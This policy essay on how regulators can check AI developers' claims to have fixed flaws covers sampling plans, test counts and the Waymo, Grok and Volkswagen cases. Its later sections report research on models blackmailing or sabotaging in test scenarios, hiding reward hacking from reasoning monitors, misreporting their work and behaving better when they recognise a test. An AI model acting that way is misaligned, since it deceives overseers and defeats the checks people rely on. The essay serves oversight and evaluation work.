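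Such limits may make some passengers less safe. Potter reported Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If so, some passengers who switched to human-driven cars for freeway trips may have faced more risk, though that figure is not specific to freeways. Waymo responded to flooding with a narrower limit. On the day of the incident, it stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. That preserved most of the service, but it depends on Waymo predicting floods correctly, and a car could still encounter flooding in a sudden storm.

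Waymo told Fox News that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving in May. Regulators should encourage such restrictions by giving developers credit for an interim limit and a date for the full fix. They also need to control when the limit ends. A company loses fares while its cars stay off the freeway, so it has a reason to finish the repair quickly but also to declare it finished too soon. Waymo reported no outside test before its cars began returning in June. A regulator could require the fix to meet the acceptance criterion in an outside test before the developer lifts the limit.

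### Trade secrets, small firms and dangerous details

A full attestation may well contain trade secrets, such as the contents of a training set or the design of a filter, but the regulator can accept those parts confidentially. NHTSA told Tesla to submit a complete version with the confidential passages marked, a redacted version for the public, its reasons for the secrecy, and a signed certificate. Tesla also had to list any document it withheld as legally privileged and explain why.

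Confidentiality can also hide the figures that outsiders need most, such as NHTSA's total for the Waymo school bus incidents. An AI regulator should make failure rates and acceptance criteria public by default. Developers may worry, as supporters of audit privilege did, that an injured user's lawyer could quote the list of remaining failures in court. A law could forbid that but might deprive injured people of their best evidence.

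The burden on small firms is a stronger objection. NHTSA sent Tesla 17 requests, many with a dozen or more parts, and a company with ten employees could not answer a list like that in eight weeks. The regulator should ask for less when a flaw is less serious, as OSHA does with workplace hazards. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a shop, a signed letter describing the flaw and the change is enough. If its advice could injure someone, the developer should supply all nine items, whatever its size, because a small company's chatbot can do as much harm to a user as a large one's. Small firms could get more time or free testing. A clinic that rents its model cannot explain how the model was trained, so the company that trained it should have to supply those details.

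Publishing how a flaw works can be dangerous. If a certain phrasing gets a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, anyone who read it in the attestation could use it, and it might work on other companies' chatbots too. The developer should give the regulator the full details at once but publish only the type of flaw, its severity and the versions affected. The regulator can publish the rest after it has verified the fix and other developers have had time to check their own models. Security researchers do something similar when they give a software company a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish a vulnerability. The regulator should set the publication date, so that a developer cannot keep an embarrassing flaw secret by calling it dangerous. For a model that people have already downloaded, the dangerous details may have to stay confidential much longer, because the developer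 cannot repair those copies.

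## Which claims to check and how many tests to run

Retesting one fix to a chatbot can take thousands of graded conversations, so a regulator that receives 200 attestations a year probably cannot retest them all. It has to decide which attestations to check and how many tests to run on each fix.

### Choosing the attestations

The US military had a similar problem with bullets in World War II. Untested bullets might fail in battle, but firing every bullet to test it would have left none to ship. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* describes how the military instead tested a random sample from each batch and used the result to accept or reject the whole batch. Harold Dodge, who helped popularize the method, wrote in 1942 that inspectors should check more for more important characteristics and less when past quality has been good.

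An AI regulator can follow Dodge by sorting attestations according to how much harm the flaw could do. Suppose it can afford 40 retests a year. It might divide the 200 attestations like this:

| Treatment | Example of a flaw | Attestations | Retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept on paper | A shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | 108 | 8, chosen at random |
| Sample at random | A bank's chatbot misstates its fees | 80 | 20, chosen at random |
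| Verify before closing the case | A chatbot gives medical advice that could injure someone | 12 | 12 |

The regulator should do the sorting itself, because a developer has an obvious reason to describe its flaw as minor.

A regulator that checked 20 of the 200 attestations at random, without sorting them first, would learn something but deter very little. Suppose 20 of the 200 are false. The chance that the first one picked is true is 180/200, then 179/199 for the second if the first was true, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about an 11% chance that all 20 are true, so the regulator has an 89% chance of finding at least one false attestation. On average, though, it finds only two of the false ones and closes the other 18 cases as fixed. Each developer faces just a 10% chance of a check, while in the Texas example, even with the highest daily penalty, the chance of exposure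 had to be 21% to make a cheap patch unprofitable.

Mathematicians study this kind of problem as an "inspection game", in which an inspector checks whether someone who may gain by breaking a rule has kept it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the inspector two aims, to deter violations and to quickly detect any that still occur. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), treats the problem as an extension of ordinary statistical testing. The extension is needed because developers may fix less when they expect fewer checks, whereas a batch of bullets does not get worse when the army tests fewer of them. In the table, a developer with a flaw of medium severity faces a 25% chance of a retest. If retests catch 90% of bad patches, a bad patch has a 22.5% chance of being exposed, just above the 21% in the Texas example.

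Picking the 28 retests at random means any developer could be checked, though it leaves fewer retests for the developers the regulator trusts least. If the regulator checks only large companies, or only those with complaints against them, the others will learn that nobody is checking them.

Random checks, unlike targeted ones, also let the regulator estimate the overall share of attestations that are false, although one year's results give only a rough estimate. If 2 of 20 random retests find a bad fix, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad fixes runs from about 1% to 32%. If 8 of 80 do, it runs from about 4% to 19%. Pooling several years of results would therefore be worthwhile. The regulator should keep separate figures for each severity group because it checks the groups at different rates.

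Past results can also determine how strict each retest is. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on manufacturing, describes a scheme in which an inspector examines 20 items from each batch and normally accepts the batch if no more than one is defective. After rejecting a batch, the inspector accepts the next only if none of the 20 is defective, and returns to the normal rule once a batch passes. If 8% of items are defective, the stricter rule raises the chance of rejection from 48% to 81%. It also rejects about a third of batches in which only 2% are defective. A regulator that applied a similar rule to developers whose last fix had failed would therefore sometimes reject good fixes.

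### How many clean tests a fix needs

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of relevant conversations. Each test then has a 1 − *p* chance of going well, and *n* independent tests all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The regulator wants that probability to be no more than 5% if the failure rate is as high as *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

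*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The costs below assume a hypothetical $10 to run and grade each conversation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
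| 1 in 100 | 299 | About $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About $300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About $3 million |

An official can estimate the number of tests without a calculator. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the number of clean tests needed is about 3/*p*. Similarly, *n* clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

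A developer that reports no failures in 50 tests has likewise ruled out only failure rates above about 6%. The medical chatbot described earlier, which gave dangerous advice in 2% of relevant conversations, would have passed all 50 tests 36% of the time without any fix.

The 5% is the chance that a chatbot exactly at the limit passes. The chance that a chatbot that passed is bad also depends on how many bad fixes developers submit. A 5% limit on that first chance doesn't suit every flaw. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and at first thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. That regulator needs 915 clean tests before release becomes the better choice.

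### When the test finds failures

Allowing no failures lets a regulator catch a bad fix with the fewest tests, but it also rejects many good fixes. The company in the medical example agreed to a limit of 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations, which takes 598 tests without a failure to demonstrate. If its new version fails 2 times in 1,000, well within the limit, it has a 70% chance of failing at least once in those 598 tests and being rejected. The regulator can reduce that risk by running more tests and allowing some failures.

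| Tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at 5 per 1,000 | Chance of passing at 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 1,550 | 3 | 5% | 62% |
| 3,400 | 10 | 5% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 16 | 4% | 97% |

In manufacturing, the chance of rejecting a good batch is called the "producer's risk" and the chance of accepting a bad one is the "customer's risk". *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives their usual values as 5% and 10%, respectively. The plan with 5,000 tests keeps both risks below these values. The company would pass under this plan if an outside tester matched its own result of 11 failures in 5,000.

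Testing in two stages can save money. In an example from the same chapter, a one-stage plan has the inspector examine 134 items and accept the batch if no more than 3 are defective. In a two-stage plan, the inspector first examines 88 items, accepts the batch if at most 1 is defective and rejects it if 4 or more are. If 2 or 3 are defective, the inspector examines another 88 and accepts the batch if no more than 4 items are defective across both samples. The two plans give nearly the same protection, but the two-stage plan needs fewer inspections on average because very good and very bad batches seldom reach the second stage.

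The plan should be part of the acceptance criterion, because the percentages in the table no longer apply if the regulator can add tests until the results look acceptable, or if the developer can keep resubmitting. A fix with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Before resubmitting a failed fix, the developer should explain what it changed. The new version should be tested on new questions, because otherwise the developer could block the few questions that the old version got wrong.

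Officials should also be careful with the error bars in a developer's report. The usual formula gives an error of zero when a test finds no failures, even if the test had only 20 questions. In simulations of tests with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian one.

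### What the Grok retests show about improvement

Reuters' two rounds of requests to Grok show how hard it is to tell from a small comparison whether a model has improved. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January, a fall from 82% to 67%. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that if Grok had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear in about one comparison in ten. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3.

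Grok may well have improved, since a fall of 15 points fits the data better than no change. The reporters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

The mix of prompts could also have affected the result. According to the Irish Examiner, 31 of the 45 images in the first round followed a warning that the person was particularly vulnerable, and 17 followed a statement that the images would be used to degrade the person. If the second round had more prompts like these, Grok might have refused more often even if its safeguards had not changed.

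It is unclear whether Grok improved, but the late-January result alone is enough to reject a claim that xAI had stopped it from making such images. The result has a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 80%, so even at the low end, Grok would comply with more than half of such requests. The reporters wrote the prompts to probe the safeguards, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use of Grok.

It generally takes many more tests to show that a low failure rate has fallen than to show that it is below a limit. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability takes 4,670 prompts for each version in a two-sided test, compared with 299 tests without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%. The same applies to new faults, such as needless refusals. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examined a claim that OpenAI's o1 model was both safer than its rivals and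 less prone to refuse harmless requests. On a public set of 250 prompts that tests for needless refusals, o1 was right about 232 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, a gap that chance could easily produce. OpenAI's claim held up only because the company had also run larger internal tests.

A regulator should therefore normally ask for a failure rate below a stated limit and treat the comparison with the old version as supporting evidence. For a large improvement, such as the medical chatbot's fall from 2% to 0.2%, the comparison needs only several hundred conversations with each version.

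### When 299 tests are worth fewer

The formulas assume that each test is an independent random draw from the situations the regulator cares about. AI tests often violate this assumption, and the resulting error nearly always favors the developer.

Many test sets contain groups of similar questions, such as 25 rewordings of one request. If a chatbot handles one rewording well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each adds less information than a new question would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. With groups of 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 tests then count as about 88 independent tests, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above roughly 3.4%, rather than 1%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found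 that allowing for related questions could make the standard error on popular tests more than three times larger. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, describes a more detailed method that also estimates how difficult each question is.

Asking the same question repeatedly shows whether the chatbot still fails on that question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting meant to make a model's answers least random, and warned that three or fewer runs per prompt cannot guarantee that a model is free of failures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run misclassified about 7.5% of prompts for one small model, compared with 5% for three runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference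 via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for a given prompt settled after about 20 to 50 runs. If the regulator instead wants to know how often users get dangerous answers, it will learn more from 1,000 different questions asked once each than from 20 questions asked 50 times each.

A report should also specify whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur points to Anthropic's safety report for Claude 2, in which Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful responses is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts that produced one.

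A random sample represents only the population it was drawn from. Kaur compared two popular safety test sets with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots, and found that the test questions were about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The test sets imitate attackers, so they might resemble real attacks more than ordinary use, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. A sample may also include very few tests that represent some groups of users. If a model passes 299 tests and only 30 of them are in Spanish, the Spanish results rule out only failure rates above about 10% for Spanish speakers. A regulator who wants the same assurance for Spanish speakers as for users overall needs 299 tests in Spanish.

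Finally, the formulas assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, which is not always true of recent models.

### Four sources of tests

The regulator should always rerun the reported examples, because a fix that fails on them has not worked. Each example needs several runs. If a question used to produce a dangerous answer one time in five, it takes 14 clean runs to rule out, with 95% confidence, that it still does so that often. Even then, the result covers only the questions tested.

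**Unseen variations**, meaning new questions of the same kind, give the best estimate of a failure rate. For the medical chatbot, a tester could draw real conversations at random, remove personal details and change the drug, the symptoms or the language. The developer must not see these questions beforehand. In July 2026, NIST announced a program that tests models on data their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Researchers and other experts can contribute test sets, so a regulator might be able to have one built for a common type of flaw.

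If failures are concentrated in one area, the tester can get by with fewer runs by testing that area more heavily. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each of several simple math problems. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned where failures occurred, sampled more from there and corrected for the extra sampling. This cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, though usually by less than 20.

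In the medical example, questions about children's drug doses made up 5% of the test conversations and had a failure rate of 2.8%, while the rate for everything else was about 0.08%. A tester who ran 1,000 conversations of each type would make the correction by multiplying 2.8% by 0.05 and 0.08% by 0.95, then adding the results to get an overall rate of about 0.22%. Without the correction, the dosing questions would make the chatbot look far worse than it is.

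A skilled tester who adjusts each question to the chatbot's last reply can find failures that random questions would almost never reach. One repeatable failure is enough to disprove a developer's claim to have eliminated a behavior, but it does not show how common the failure is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that such searches can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss real problems by looking in the wrong place.

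When a skilled tester finds nothing, the regulator needs to know how good the tester is. One way to find out is to have the tester try the old version of the model, if the developer kept it. Suppose, as in a hypothetical case from Kaur, that a tester's campaign breaks 90% of flawed models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a flawed one (0.9/0.1). Kaur calculates that fixed questions that a flawed model fails one time in 1,000 would have to be run about 4,400 times without a failure to provide as much evidence. But if the tester would also break 90% of acceptable models, finding nothing is no evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur also warns against counting a hundred linked questions as a hundred tests, because the whole campaign is a single trial. To get a second trial, the regulator has to start again with a different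 tester.

Some failures are so rare that only field records from real use can show how often they happen. Interpreting those records requires exposure data, a count of how often the product was in a situation where it could have failed. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, it had a media report of one incident. It also knew that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA concluded from that mileage and what Waymo had told it that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

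At two million miles a week, Waymo would need about a week and a half without an incident to show that its incident rate is below one per million miles. To show a rate below one per 100 million miles, it would need 300 million miles without an incident, which would take nearly three years. By then it would have changed its software many times, and miles driven on old versions might not count.

Miles are also the wrong measure for this flaw, because a car can pass a stopped school bus illegally only if it meets one. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped buses a week, three clean weeks would show that they passed fewer than 1 in 1,000. If they met 50 a week, the same evidence would take 60 weeks, longer than a school year. Waymo has not published how many its cars meet. Private tests could not easily supply enough encounters. Even if Waymo's two cars had stopped correctly 100 times during the four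 hours in Austin's parking lot, that would have ruled out only failure rates above about 3%.

Complaints are a poor substitute for exposure data because many people who get a bad answer don't realize it or don't report it. Drug safety has the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. If a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, companies are supposed to apply the rule of three to the number of patients in those trials, although this may overstate the risk. An AI regulator could still use complaints to decide what to test.

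### What testing costs

The $10 per conversation in the earlier table is a guess, and expert work can cost far more. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and experienced attorneys labeled at an estimated cost of $2 million, or almost $4,000 per contract. Automated grading is much cheaper but introduces errors. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five, the regulator needs 373 apparently clean tests instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, a perfect chatbot will appear to fail about three of 299 tests. A sensible compromise is to have software grade every answer and clinicians review all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest.

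Measuring a very low rate precisely requires even more runs than showing that it is below a limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million runs.

Forecasting may eventually reduce these costs. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually produced a safe one, then used the ten riskiest questions to predict the worst result in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for deciding where to look, but an error of that size could make a model appear to meet a limit that it badly exceeds. The method also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions, and attackers have a strong incentive to ask different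 ones.

### When a restriction has to stay

Suppose the medical company wants its chatbot to answer questions about children's drug doses again. A wrong dose could kill a child, so the regulator sets a limit of 1 dangerous answer in 100,000. To show that the chatbot meets this limit, the company would need 299,572 test conversations without a dangerous answer, at a cost of about $3 million. After one failure, it would have to start over or run a larger test. Kaur argues that for failures this rare, regulators should stop asking for larger test sets and require other kinds of evidence. Until the company has such evidence, the chatbot should keep declining these questions.

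A restriction may also have to stay because nobody knows which situations to sample. This is common when the danger comes from attackers, who choose their questions after studying the safeguards. Even if a model resists every past attack it is tested on, regulators can't infer an upper limit on how often new attacks will succeed.

Keeping a restriction also carries risk, since some parents who cannot get an answer from the chatbot will guess the dose. The regulator can reduce that risk by restricting only the dangerous part of the product and by letting the company collect evidence under supervision. For example, a pharmacist could review each answer about a child's dose before the parent sees it. The company would learn how often the chatbot is wrong in real use without exposing children to its mistakes. Waymo could similarly gather freeway miles with a trained driver ready to take over.

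The company could also redesign the feature so that it needs less testing. If the chatbot could give children's doses only by copying them from an approved table of 400 entries, a pharmacist could check every entry in a few days. Testers would still have to check that the chatbot picks the right entry and adds nothing to it, but they would no longer have to sample from an unlimited range of possible doses.

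## How a model can pass the retest with the flaw still present

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars met US emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. An independent study in 2014 by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation cast doubt on the cars' emissions in everyday use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, according to EPA's notice of violation of September 18, 2015. In December 2014, the company announced a voluntary recall to install new software meant to correct the problem.

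In 2015 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, checked Volkswagen's claimed fix by testing recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road. It found that the recall had brought only a limited benefit. Volkswagen suggested further technical causes, but none explained the results. EPA and CARB would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and Volkswagen then admitted that its software recognized emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The regulators' joint announcement, CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

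The standard laboratory test could not have exposed the failed recall, because the cars had also passed that test before the recall. An AI regulator can guard against this by running its retest on the old version of the model first. If that version passes despite its known flaw, the test cannot detect the flaw, and a pass by the new version is very weak evidence that the flaw is fixed.

Afterward, EPA told manufacturers it would add tests designed to look for such software and would no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). CARB announced enhanced testing of modern diesel cars. It also rejected Volkswagen's next recall plan, and CARB's chair, Mary Nichols, accused the company of cheating on the tests and then trying to cover it up (CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

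Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized the emissions test. Training can produce an AI model that does the same without anyone intending it, so a model can pass a retest with its flaw intact even if everyone at the developer is honest.

### Repairs that fit only the test

Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional scenarios where Claude works as an agent, using software tools as well as answering questions. In these scenarios, Claude can achieve its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training the behavior out. The amounts in the table are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

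| Examples added in training | Amount | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Claude declines to do wrong in scenarios much like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, but Claude also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

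Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice did best on one such audit, although its training examples resembled the test much less and contained about one twenty-eighth as much text. A regulator who saw only the last column would rate these two repairs, the best in the table, as equal.

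Anthropic also used the near-test scenarios to train a model that it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without doing much to reduce it.

Whether the repair to Sonnet 4.5 counts as a fix depends on how the regulator described the flaw. Anthropic fixed it if the flaw was blackmail in a particular kind of scenario, but only partly fixed it if the flaw was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a goal. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem is sensible when the problem really is narrow, such as a specific trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

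The flaw had probably survived Anthropic's earlier safety training for a similar reason. Nearly all the safety examples used to train the Claude 4 models were conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for agents. Adding tool descriptions and more varied standing instructions to the training conversations made behavior on the test improve somewhat faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

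A tester can look for narrow repairs by running held-out tests, which contain items the developer has not seen, in settings other than those where the developer trained the fix. Suppose the medical company retrained its chatbot on single questions from patients. The tester could put the same medical problems into long conversations, documents that a user asks the chatbot to summarize, and tasks for an agent that orders repeat prescriptions. If the failure rate is 2 per 1,000 for single questions and 15 per 1,000 for the prescription agent, the company has fixed the chatbot but not the agent.

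Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in one of the fictional scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a different name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. Businesses that rent a model often give it a name of their own, so a retest under the developer's name alone could miss failures that the businesses' customers will see.

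A tester can also use the developer's account of the cause to choose what else to test. The medical company said the flaw came from a training reward for reassuring answers. If it was right, the old version should also have been too reassuring about worn brakes or an unpaid tax bill, and the new version should be less so. If only the medical answers improved, either the company misidentified the cause or it trained the model on medical questions without dealing with the cause.

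There is some evidence that models that misbehave in one way tend to misbehave in others. *why do models task game* found a significant correlation, across many models, between cheating on agent tasks and making up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a nonexistent software tool. This is weak evidence of a shared tendency, because some developers may work harder than others on both problems. It is still a good reason to measure related behaviors, especially since asking about a nonexistent tool costs much less than running a long agent task.

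A claim to have deleted the training examples that caused a flaw needs the same kind of check. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned its behavior from example responses written by another model, the teacher. This Gemini was sometimes confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Removing certain small sets of prompts from the training data did not get rid of either behavior, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. Engels and Nanda do not yet know which features of the remaining examples passed on the behaviors. This was informal research on a few traits, but it means that a developer could delete every example that visibly shows the flaw, report this truthfully, and still release a model that has it.

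### When the flaw moves out of view

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text, usually with another model's help, to catch misbehavior. They often look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task. A model may write in its reasoning that it is about to do this, which makes the reward hacking easy to find.

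*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

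Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed 112 shortcuts at the start and 459 at the end. If the monitor reported how often the model talked about hacking, the figures would show a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

Google also did a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the process that assigned penalties. In that run, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The silence was therefore probably caused by the penalty and not by the model becoming terser as it trained. But this was one small run that did not lead to a production model, so the numbers may be quite different elsewhere. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

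A model can also hide its misbehavior without planning to. In *why do models task game*, models misrepresented their work, but their reasoning beforehand often showed no sign of a plan to deceive, only something like a note that it was time to summarize. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected an intention or just a bad habit. Either way, a tester who searched the reasoning in those cases for an intention to mislead would have found nothing.

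The remedy is to check what the model did as well as what it wrote about it, which for a coding agent means running the program and reading the code. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) recounts nearly trusting the model's descriptions while testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them sounded so honest that the grader seemed to have a bug. On closer inspection, the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly, but significantly, from those in the code.

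A similar shift could happen in the medical chatbot's answers. Suppose the company trains the chatbot with an automated grader that looks for explicit wrong doses. The chatbot might stop stating doses and start telling parents that the amount on an adult packet is "usually fine" for a child. The grader would record fewer dangerous answers, but a parent who followed the advice would be no safer. The attestation should therefore disclose which graders and monitors the developer used in training, so the regulator can use different ones in the retest. The clinicians' random sample of unflagged answers is especially important because a displaced flaw will be among them.

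### When a model recognizes the test

Models increasingly raise the possibility that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that leading Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

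These figures do not show that the models behave differently in tests. Anthropic permits Claude to point out that a situation looks like a test, but asks it to behave consistently whether or not it is one. The test results of a model that does this would be sound even if it recognized every test.

A retest can badly underestimate a flaw if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose the medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations that it recognizes as tests and in 2% of all others. It recognizes 95% of the regulator's test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. The regulator would measure a failure rate of about 0.2%, well within the agreed limit of 0.5%. Real users would get dangerous advice in about 1.9% of conversations, almost as often as before the fix. Running more tests of the same kind would make the regulator's estimate more precise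 without bringing it closer to the rate for real users.

A regulator therefore needs to know how much the model's behavior changes, and few developers publish that, though Anthropic comes fairly close. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and that this had affected a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a regulator cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

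Some outside researchers and developers have tried to measure the effect directly:

- **A sentence about the test.** peralice gave Fable models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.
- **Tests compared with real use.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests.
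- **Beliefs about the grader.** Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI trained two copies of an o3 model on documents that gave them opposite ideas of what an automated grader rewarded. The task was to promise a supervisor not to edit a file and then do work that required editing it. The copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time (钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026)).

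Telling a model what a test measures seems to affect its behavior more than telling it only that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they told a model that it was in an evaluation. Telling a model the test's true objective shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a false objective shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction. peralice's one line, which made a large difference, also told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behavior, which hints at what a good result would be. The o3 experiment fits the same pattern, since its two copies differed in what they had learned about the grader. The documents in that experiment also described the company's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the model seems to have followed the grader rather than the leaders.

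None of these experiments is conclusive on its own. peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and chose the one wording change that had seemed most informative in earlier tests. The o3 copies came from a late stage of training and had learned their beliefs artificially. Hsu and Arnesen had to compare tests with real situations that were similar but not identical, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Together, the experiments are still good evidence that what a model thinks a test is for can matter more than whether it recognizes the test.

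Testers therefore need tests that resemble ordinary use and do not reveal what they measure. For the medical chatbot, questions adapted from real conversations are a good start, if the chatbot is tested with the same instructions, tools and filters as the public product. Real users misspell drug names, change the subject and mention the important symptom last. A neat paragraph with every relevant fact and one obvious danger is easy for a human reader to recognize as a test question, and probably for a model as well.

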